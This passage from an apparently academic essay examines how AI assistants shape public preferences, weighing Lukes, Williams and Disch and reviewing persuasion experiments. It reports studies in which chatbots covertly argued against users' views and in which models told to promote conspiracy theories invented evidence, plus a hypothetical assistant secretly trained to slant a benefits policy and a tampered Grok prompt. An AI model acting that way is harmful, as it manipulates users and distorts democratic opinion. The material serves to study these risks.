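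She could have condemned the search on the ground of reflexivity alone. The leaders had already fixed the outcome of the process, so people who took part by demanding more inspections could not change anything. That verdict depends on the principle that people should have a real chance to contest what others do in their name, not on what the public would otherwise have wanted. The principle is a moralised baseline, but a fairly modest one, because two people who disagree about a war can both accept it even if they could hardly agree on what an enlightened public would think of the war.

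A more serious problem is that very effective influence may leave nobody to object. If a group comes into existence only when someone represents it, then a group that nobody has ever represented has no interests to suppress. Disch's critics have asked how far she means to take this idea. A moderate constructivist can say that people's circumstances exist before anyone organises them. Quarry workers who breathe the same dust have the same damaged lungs, whether or not they see themselves as a group with a grievance. A critic of manipulation can then point to the harm that the workers don't mention, but only by claiming to know that damaged lungs are bad for them even if they never complain.

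### Power over wants

The British social theorist Steven Lukes built a theory of power around silence of this kind. His book *Power* (Lukes 2005, first published in 1974) distinguishes three dimensions of power. In the first, one side wins an open dispute. In the second, one side keeps the issue off the agenda, so no decision is taken against it. In the third, one side shapes what the other wants, so no dispute arises.

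Lukes's best-known case comes from a study of air pollution in two neighbouring cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against its dirty air in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, did not act until 1962. Lukes thought it reasonable to assume that, other things being equal, the people of Gary would rather not be poisoned, and that the company's power helped explain why they did so little about the pollution for so long.

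For Lukes, A has power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. To find the third dimension of power, he therefore needs to know people's real interests, which he defined as what they would want if they could choose fairly autonomously. *Social Theory and the Problem of Power Part 5* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) reports a common objection that this defines interests by hypothetical desires. If people's actual preferences don't reveal their interests, an observer has to decide what would reveal them.

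Lukes suggested looking at what people do when power over them weakens. Members of India's lowest castes sometimes converted to other religions when they had the chance, which suggests that they had not wholly accepted their place. This evidence resembles the rebound in support for a railway once people learn that it is legal after all, and it has the same limitation. Converts have also heard a new message, so their conversion might reflect the influence of that message rather than an old wish.

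Lukes had suggested that the greatest power is to control what other people desire. Elster doubted that rulers can do this on purpose, and replied that subjects' contentment may benefit their rulers without the rulers having caused it. If the people of Gary got used to smoke because they could see no way to stop it, their resignation benefited the company, but the company need not have instilled it.

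Lukes can answer that power need not be intentional, and that those who hold it may not know they are shaping anyone's wants. This addresses Elster's doubt about deliberate planning, but we still need evidence that the company caused the resignation, intentionally or not. Likewise, if an AI company profits because people have come to trust machines more than officials, we need evidence that the company caused that trust. Those who would gain from a change in public opinion do not always get one. Page and Shapiro note that heavy publicity in the 1980s failed to overcome Americans' distaste for aiding the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

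Feminist theorists have studied influence too widespread to trace to any one company or ruler. The American political theorist Nancy Hirschmann argued in *The Subject of Liberty* (2003) that societies construct women's preferences at several levels. For example, an ideology might describe women as unsuited to paid work. Employers who believe it do not train or hire women, so women become dependent on men. In time the description enters the language that women use to understand themselves and what they want. Hirschmann did not think that women had true preferences underneath this social construction, and she thought that men were socially constructed too. She objected that women have had too small a part in constructing the world that forms them.

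The British philosopher Clare Chambers drew a more definite test from similar premises in *Sex, Culture, and Justice* (2008). She argued that people's choices do not justify an inequality if the choice leaves them worse off than those who choose differently and identifiable social pressures steer them towards it. For example, women who get cosmetic breast implants take on surgical risks to meet a beauty standard that men do not face. Chambers thought a state could be justified in banning such operations, even though women choose them.

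Chambers can criticise a preference that a whole society shares without describing what people would want in some other society. But she needs a view of what counts as being worse off, and a woman who is delighted with her implants may not share it. So, like Lukes, she relies on a judgement about people's interests that some of those people reject.

### Williams's test

The British philosopher Bernard Williams looked for a way to criticise power over beliefs without anyone having to decide what people's real interests are. Governments and other powerful bodies often defend their position by pointing out that people accept it. Williams argued that this acceptance does not justify the power if the power produced it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he proposed asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

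Suppose a king's subjects believe that God appointed him, and their only grounds are that priests have told them so since childhood. If they learn that the king picks and pays the priests and dismisses any who teach otherwise, they will probably lose confidence in their belief. By contrast, someone who learns that the government told her state school to teach the periodic table will probably still believe in it, since she can find plenty of other evidence for it.

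Williams's test resembles Bruckner's question about whether a person would endorse a preference after learning where it came from. But Bruckner wanted to know whether the preference was rational, while Williams wanted to know whether it could help justify someone's power. Williams's test also requires less than enlightened preference does, because people need to understand only where the belief came from. They do not have to imagine themselves with full information or without a society.

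One difficulty with the test is that a thorough enough upbringing will affect how people react to learning about that upbringing. In Begon's example, a woman knows that she accepts her exclusion from politics because of her beliefs about women, and she approves. The subjects might learn that the crown pays the priests and conclude that God works through those payments. People might also make the opposite error and abandon a sound belief, such as that a vaccine is safe, because they discover that a company they dislike paid for the campaign that convinced them.

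### One assistant under both tests

We can try both tests on an invented case. A government plans to let a company's AI system decide who receives disability benefits, and most people get their news from the same company's assistant. The company has secretly trained the assistant to make the plan sound attractive. Everything the assistant says is true, but it presents the plan as a contest between taxpayers who want quick decisions and officials who want to keep their jobs. It seldom mentions disabled claimants, who would lose the right to have a person reconsider their case. Support for the plan rises from 35% to 60%.

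To apply Williams's test, researchers could take a random sample of the public and explain to half of it how the company trained the assistant. If support fell to 45% in that half and stayed at 60% in the other, this would suggest that at least 15% of the public supports the plan only because they don't know where their view came from. The company could not use that support to justify its new power. It could still point to the other 45%, though some of these people may not have properly understood the explanation and might change their minds later.

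Disch's test leads to a different complaint, that the assistant brought taxpayers together against officials but left out claimants, who had the most to lose. Leaving them out would count against the company even if support had stayed at 60% after people learned about the training, because a majority's considered approval does not give claimants a way to challenge what the majority approved.

Changing the details can make the two tests disagree.

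| Version of the case | Williams | Disch |
|---|---|---|
| The company hides the training, and the assistant leaves claimants out | Fails, as far as support drops when people find out | Fails |
| The company announces the training, users don't mind, and the assistant still leaves claimants out | Passes | Fails |
| The company hides the training, but the assistant covers claimants' objections and helps them to organise | Fails, as far as support drops when people find out | Mostly passes |

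The second version is a reason not to rely on Williams alone. People who are not disabled may lose nothing under the plan, so learning how they came to support it gives them little reason to reconsider. Disch's test is not enough by itself either, as the third version shows. Lively public argument does not entitle a company to cite support that would disappear if people knew what it had done. The secrecy would also count against the company under Disch's test if it kept opponents from challenging the training itself.

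Williams's test also covers fewer cases than Disch's. Taken strictly, it does not apply to the hidden sponsor who pays an assistant to promote a land tax, because people who come to favour the tax are not thereby accepting the sponsor's power. Disch's test does apply, because we can use it to ask whether the assistant gave the people who would pay the tax a chance to recognise their common interest and object.

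Williams's test compares people who know how the assistant influenced them with people who do not, and Disch's concerns who could take part in the argument. Neither uses the original 35% as a measure of what the public really wanted. That figure came from older news media, which may have ignored claimants just as thoroughly.

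## With what have researchers compared AI influence, and what did they find?

If support for a policy rises from 35% to 60% after an AI assistant becomes widely used, surveys alone cannot show how much of the rise the assistant caused. To find out, researchers run experiments in which some people talk to an AI system and others do something else. Someone who spends ten minutes discussing a tax with a chatbot might otherwise have talked to a canvasser, searched the internet or not thought about tax at all. Each alternative is a different counterfactual baseline, and researchers have to choose one.

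### No persuasion

The simplest comparison is with people nobody tried to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. In an average version of the experiment, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they initially disagreed. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

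Facts and evidence worked better than psychological techniques. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Telling a model to provide plenty of information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive, but this instruction made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on information and 78% of the time otherwise.

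The false claims may not have been what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Finding false statements in an assistant's conversations therefore does not show that those statements changed anyone's preferences.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of what a model says. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of assigning people to a type of conversation, but identifying the effect of the conversation's content requires further assumptions. A therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot would probably reply differently and end up in different conversations. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues can be confident that telling models to use facts made the models more persuasive, but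 less confident that the facts themselves were responsible.

Comparing AI persuasion with no persuasion also shows little about what AI adds to a normal election campaign, in which people already hear from parties, newspapers and friends. Because the issues were politically balanced, 9.4 points is the average movement towards whichever side the model argued for, not a net shift in public opinion.

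### Human persuaders

If an AI system replaces a human persuader, the relevant question is how much more persuasive it is than the human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models argue for the same British policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

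| Persuader | Shift towards the side argued for, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the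 persuader had lied or made things up.

Under Sunstein's 2016 definition, a flood of claims might count as manipulation because it leaves people too little chance to reflect. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the AI's long, fast messages had made it harder to think of counterarguments. If so, they would have expected its effects to fade faster than the human persuaders', but they did not find this. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

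The AI also changed behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

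These effects are much larger than the average effect of zero that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in American general elections, but much of the difference probably comes from the setting, because the canvassers in the British experiment also moved people by 6.9 points. Participants had agreed to talk, the subject was a policy rather than a choice between parties, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. The gap of about six points between the AI and the canvassers is a better guide to what would change if a campaign replaced canvassers with AI, provided that voters were willing to talk to both.

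AI influence can also be compared with advertising. According to heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, experiments before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland suggest that chatbots change more minds than adverts do. This helps a campaign decide how to spend its money, but it does not show that chatbots are a worse influence. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI persuasion could leave people better informed than whatever it replaces, even if its accuracy is far from perfect.

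### Internet search

People also ask chatbots questions that they would once have typed into a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimated that as many as 13% of eligible British voters used AI to find information relevant to their vote before the 2024 election. They then asked 1,147 people to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19), some with a chatbot and others with a search engine. On the topics they researched, both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users took slightly less time.

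Researching a topic also changed people's political views on it. Both groups came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, again to a similar degree. AI appears to have moved the chatbot users to the left when their views on these topics are compared with their views on topics they had not researched, but to have made no difference when they are compared with the search users. Neither comparison shows whether the shift was a distortion, because accurate facts, slanted sources or the choice of statements could have produced it.

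Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found something similar when they asked Americans about crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those who had no help, but the benefit was not substantively different from that of using Google. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes from the British experiment that chatbots left people better informed. They knew more than before, but they would have been just as well informed if they had used a search engine.

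In a second experiment, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large effects in the persuasion experiments, because participants here were researching factual questions and the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side. If it pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, these effects could have cancelled out.

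Search is also becoming harder to use as an AI-free baseline, because many search engines now show AI-written summaries. An experiment that found no difference between a chatbot and such a search engine might only show that two AI systems had the same effect.

### Open and covert persuasion

An experiment that pays people to discuss politics cannot show how often they would do so by choice. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers gave some of them a version that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unaltered version, and eight weeks later some of them had a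 single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their views on the same policy.

On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a small effect from the covert argument.

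The covert chatbot had few chances to argue for basic income. It raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people who used it never saw the policy mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the chatbot did mention the policy, the relevant sentences ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Other political topics might offer even fewer openings. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude were about elections or voting.

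The covert arguments about basic income may have had little effect mainly because people seldom discussed the subject with the chatbot for long, so the result doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions, either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version had about five times the effect of the basic income arguments, and over half of that effect remained three weeks later.

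The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert argument might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. If open persuasion fades as quickly as it did in the British experiments, the difference between 1 and 21 points would shrink over time. The chatbot also argued against whatever view each person held, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A company trying to win a referendum would argue for the same side with everyone.

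On Susser and colleagues' account, the covert chatbot is the better candidate for manipulation because it hid what it was doing, yet it changed far fewer opinions than the chatbot that argued openly. Users still rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could have a larger effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but would be easier to catch. They changed only the model's instructions, and they warn that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. They add that even a small effect could decide a close election.

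### True and false conclusions

Researchers cannot tell whether a conversation informed or misled people from how much it changed their beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version gave similar results. Nearly all the theories were false, so arguing for them generally moved people away from the truth and arguing against them moved people toward it, by similar amounts.

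Users' opinions of the AI would not have revealed the difference either. In these two experiments, people thought the model arguing for the conspiracy made stronger arguments and told them more they hadn't heard before.

Telling the standard model to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, which gained only 4.6 points, but left it about as good at debunking them. It became worse at promoting them partly because it sometimes refused to argue for a theory, or started to and ended up arguing against it. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A standard that checks an assistant's statements one at a time can miss this, as with the assistant that promoted a disability benefits plan without saying anything false.

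The final experiment used four newer models. The researchers told them that they could invent evidence but left their built-in safeguards in place.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief, in points | Tried to promote it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

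GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Its developer's choices therefore reversed the direction in which the same request moved people.

After the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants what the AI had done, and another AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is a little like Williams's test, because people gave up a belief when they learned how they had come to hold it. But they also heard new arguments against the theory, which probably explain why belief fell below its original level. The correction went too far if the aim was to undo the manipulation, but the original level was the wrong target if the aim was to leave people with accurate beliefs.

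Truth works well as a standard here because the experiment concerned beliefs, and fact-checking could show that the theories were false. It is less useful for preferences, because fact-checkers can assess a claim about what a carbon tax would cost but not whether a voter should care more about the climate or about cheap petrol.

### Deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the effects of AI conversations with those of four deliberative polls run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Such polls offer a standard for preferences that does not require researchers to decide which policies are right. The paper argues that people who disagree about a policy can still accept a poll's balanced briefings and discussions as a legitimate way to change minds.

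| Deliberative poll | American participants | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked-choice voting and the ease of voting |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

The researchers took 65 proposals from these polls and recruited 4,088 other Americans. Three-quarters of them discussed one of 12 topics with one of six AI models, and the rest chatted about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

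Proposals that gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and the questions about chatbots. The researchers found no such association among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel, so discussing the topic seems to have mattered, not just using a chatbot.

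Two processes can have different effects even when those effects are positively associated. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by +2, +1 and −1 points, and AI conversations changed it by +1.4, +1.2 and +0.8. The two sets of changes would be perfectly correlated, even though the AI conversations raised support for the first proposal by less than deliberation did and raised support for the third, which deliberation lowered.

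Deliberation and AI conversations can also produce the same average opinion but leave the public divided differently. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal at 7 out of 10 and Republicans rate it at 3. Deliberation might change these ratings to 6.5 and 4.5, and an AI conversation might change them to 7.5 and 3.5. If the parties are the same size, average support rises by half a point in both cases, but only deliberation brings the parties closer together.

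In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the deliberative polls but did not change significantly after the AI conversations (+0.03). In a planned exploratory analysis, people's views became more spread out after AI conversations and less spread out after deliberation, though the increase did not differ significantly from that in the control group. One possible explanation is that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but the study did not test this.

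Hewitt and colleagues call their standard procedural, but they mainly compare outcomes. They acknowledge that an AI system might produce the same average shift as a deliberative poll by a completely different mechanism, so they advise against training models to match the polls.

A mismatch would not prove manipulation either. *DeliberationBench* notes that an AI system could sometimes inform people better than the poll did, and suggests investigating each large difference. Differences that benefit the company behind the model would be especially worrying, which matters for the Meta forum because more than half of the 65 proposals concerned chatbots.

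The polls also have weaknesses as a baseline. Experts had to decide what to include in the briefings, and no selection is free of bias. This is a practical version of the objection that people disagree about what an informed public should know. The polls go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and several other issues where the relevant facts had changed since the most recent poll. All the participants were American, and the ideals behind deliberative polling come from Western liberal democracy, so other societies may not accept its results as a standard.

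### Random and chronological feeds

Social media companies use recommender systems to choose what each user sees. Removing the recommender might seem to show what users would have wanted on their own. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to base a measurement on this idea. Their method uses records of what people saw and clicked on to predict how users' preferences would change under a new policy for choosing content. It then compares the predicted changes with changes the designers assume are safe.

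Ideally, the researchers would have liked to know how people's preferences would develop if they could examine all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers instead used a recommender that shows items at random. They called the changes it would produce "natural preference shifts". They then measured how far another policy departed from these shifts:

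Distance = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item by the user's actual preferences − value of the same item by her natural preferences)

Suppose a user picks three videos in a row and values them at 5, 7 and 9. If she had used the random recommender instead, her preferences would have developed differently and she would have valued the same videos at 5, 4 and 3. The distance is 0 + 3 + 6 = 9.

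The researchers tested the method on simulated users, designed so that a recommender could increase engagement by changing their preferences. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by users' current preferences at each step, but −1.09 when judged by their natural preferences. Another recommender, trained to score well on users' current, initial and natural preferences together, scored 5.28 by current preferences and 4.57 by natural ones. It produced somewhat less engagement, but the preference shifts it caused were much closer to those assumed to be safe.

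The argument depends on that assumption. A random recommender has no goal, but it draws from a catalogue that somebody made. If 80% of the videos in the catalogue promote conspiracy theories, so will most of the random recommendations. Another recommender that turned users into conspiracy theorists at the same rate would then have a distance of about zero from the random one. The method can detect a difference between two policies, but someone has to decide independently that one of them is acceptable. The researchers presented it as a cautious first step and accepted that it would also penalise harmless changes that designers had not thought to list as safe. In 2024, Carroll and a different group of colleagues compared eight objectives for such systems, only one of which was based on natural shifts.

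On real platforms, a simpler alternative to a random feed is a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election replaced the usual feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows why the algorithm may still have influenced those attitudes.

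In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

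| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but the effects of switching it off were not. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about each party's supporters. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities.

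The researchers explain the asymmetry by suggesting that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was gone. A chronological feed built from those accounts still carries the algorithm's influence, so switching people to it for seven weeks and using it as a baseline misses whatever influence persists. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the algorithmic feed was the default and people on the chronological feed may have deliberately avoided it.

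Experiments that change individual users' feeds can miss effects on the platform as a whole, because everyone else goes on posting as before. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that a chronological feed would consistently make the whole debate less segregated. This does not contradict the null result for individuals on X, because people with different views can come into contact without feeling any warmer towards each other.

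Other researchers use the platform's existing feed as the baseline. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared it with five alternatives, four of which were designed to reduce polarisation, and reports that feeds can do so without sacrificing engagement. This comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to change its feed. But calling lower polarisation an improvement is a value judgement that some people might reject. A campaign for a new civil right, for instance, may polarise a country that had agreed to ignore the people who lacked it.

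### A neutral assistant

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI assistant can be politically neutral. A moderate view is still a political view, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. People also disagree about which answers are neutral, and both training data and the people who rate a model's answers can introduce bias. If they are right, critics cannot use a neutral assistant as a baseline and describe any departure from its effects as bias.

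They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality instead. An assistant could refuse to answer, say something related that avoids the question, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. It could give all users similar answers regardless of what it knows about them, or each user could have an assistant that shares their outlook. A company could disclose an assistant's overall bias, or a society could rely on many assistants with different biases.

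Each approach has drawbacks. Refusing to answer treats all sides alike but may leave a member of a minority group unaware of their legal rights. Presenting every reasonable view is more helpful, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and putting a weak view beside a strong one can make them look equally credible. Even a bare fact can favour one side. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant says only that they currently get 30%, she may take this as a recommendation.

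These approaches would also produce different baselines. If 30% of a country supports a land tax when assistants refuse to discuss it and 40% when they present every reasonable view, then support of 37% under a new assistant is too high by the first standard and too low by the second. Someone would still have to decide which approach users were entitled to.

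## Is mass AI influence different from older influences in a way that matters?

Nobody can build a perfectly neutral assistant, but nobody has ever run a perfectly neutral school or newspaper either. An AI company can therefore defend its influence with what might be called the parity argument:

1. Schools, newspapers and campaigns may shape what a public wants.
2. If one kind of influence is permissible, so is another, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
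3. There is no relevant difference between AI systems and these older influences.
4. Therefore AI systems may shape what a public wants.

Many people think that older institutions should shape preferences. *Constructive Alignment* describes a tradition, from Aristotle to modern democratic theory, in which a central task of public institutions is teaching people to value fairness and tolerance. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that ethics courses change students' values, and thinks this is very arguably a good thing. The company could add that the law forces children to attend school, where they may lose marks for disagreeing with the textbook, while an adult chooses to open an assistant, can argue with it and can close it. If the school's influence is acceptable, the assistant's seems easier to defend.

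Even at its strongest, the argument justifies only as much freedom for AI companies as older institutions have. A newspaper is not allowed to invent statistics, so an assistant should not be either. Many schools have to admit inspectors and many broadcasters need a licence, so a company that claims the same freedom arguably takes on similar duties. A critic who objects to AI influence can also use the comparison to conclude that some older influences were never acceptable.

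To reject the third premise, a critic needs to identify a difference, beyond novelty or power, that makes AI influence more likely to wrong people or makes its errors harder to notice and correct.

### Reach and personalisation

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. But compulsory schooling reaches nearly every child in many countries, and for far longer than most people spend discussing politics with a chatbot. Reach also matters less if the subject seldom comes up. Velez and colleagues conclude from their experiment with a covert chatbot that, to have much effect, a company would have to persuade people openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to put customers off.

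One company can reach many countries at once, which is a less familiar feature of mass AI influence. In a democracy, parents who dislike the national curriculum can vote for a government that promises to change it. They have much less control over an assistant that a foreign company trains.

Personalisation is not new either, since parents, priests and canvassers have always adapted what they say to the listener. AI systems can do this for millions of people, but personalisation added little persuasive power in the British experiments on AI persuasion. It may matter more because it makes influence harder to answer. A rival can reply to a newspaper's front page the next day because every reader sees the same one, but cannot reply to a million private conversations.

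### Concentrated control

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) cites a 2025 incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok told users that it was "instructed by my creators" to accept claims of a "white genocide" as real. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation.

Newspaper owners have long given political orders to editors, and governments have given them to textbook authors. But those orders need many people's cooperation. China's new politics curriculum took years to introduce and depended on teachers who could have taught it half-heartedly. A change to a chatbot's instructions can take effect almost at once and may need only one employee. This matters because fewer people have a chance to refuse or to warn the public. But a company can also reverse such a change quickly, whereas a student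 can lose three years to a bad textbook.

### Similarity across systems

Control by a few companies would matter less if their assistants pushed people in different directions, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that they may not. The study tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and found that models from different companies often gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. It reports that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

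Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed this evidence. In a set of answers from 43 models that the original team shared with them, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% compared it to weaving. The answers showed one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters. When they tried 12 topics with newer models, the answers about time were also among the least varied.

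Their more important criticism concerns the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of these pairs counted as converging by the original measure. The original same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so they are still more similar than this stricter baseline. But *Artificial Hivemind* did not collect human answers to the same requests, so it cannot show that models' answers are more alike than people's.

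*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to standard creativity tasks to be substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for how the answers were structured. It attributes such similarity to the models' similar designs and training methods. But models that give similar answers to creativity tasks, such as thinking of uses for a brick, need not favour the same policies, such as those on tax.

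In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the writer could edit it. Other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

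When AI had helped, readers' impressions of writers varied less on 22 of 29 measures, including how confident the writer seemed. Apparent confidence rose most for writers who had seemed hesitant. The three models also changed readers' impressions in similar ways, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure. But AI made writers' political views seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. People can therefore come to sound alike without agreeing, and their readers may conclude that the public is more certain and more divided than it is.

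Older media can be similar to each other too. Hundreds of local newspapers may print the same report from one news agency, and any slant in the report will reach all their readers.

### Difficulty of detection

AI writing assistants can also change their users' opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of the question. Their paragraphs took that side twice as often as those of people who wrote without AI, and they were significantly more likely to say they agreed with it.

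*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, on issues including the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that few people realise AI is pushing them to think a certain way (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The influence may be easy to miss because the suggestion becomes part of the user's own sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who write with AI take mental shortcuts and lose some of the learning that writing normally brings.

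A company may not be able to correct the influence just by warning people about it. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up study, warnings about such distortions had no reliable effect on either choice. Some writers may have accepted the distortion in return for clearer prose, so these results do not prove that the AI tricked them.

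Older influences can be equally hard to notice, since a pupil seldom knows what her textbook leaves out. But researchers could compare China's old and new textbooks, while outsiders normally cannot read an assistant's private conversations. Assistants are easier to study than teachers in one respect, because researchers can repeat the same request many times. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 9,000 metaphors this way from 15 models, but they could not realistically have asked a teacher to give the same lesson 50 times to check for bias. How easily outsiders can detect AI influence therefore depends partly on how much access companies give them.

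### Feedback between AI systems and human values

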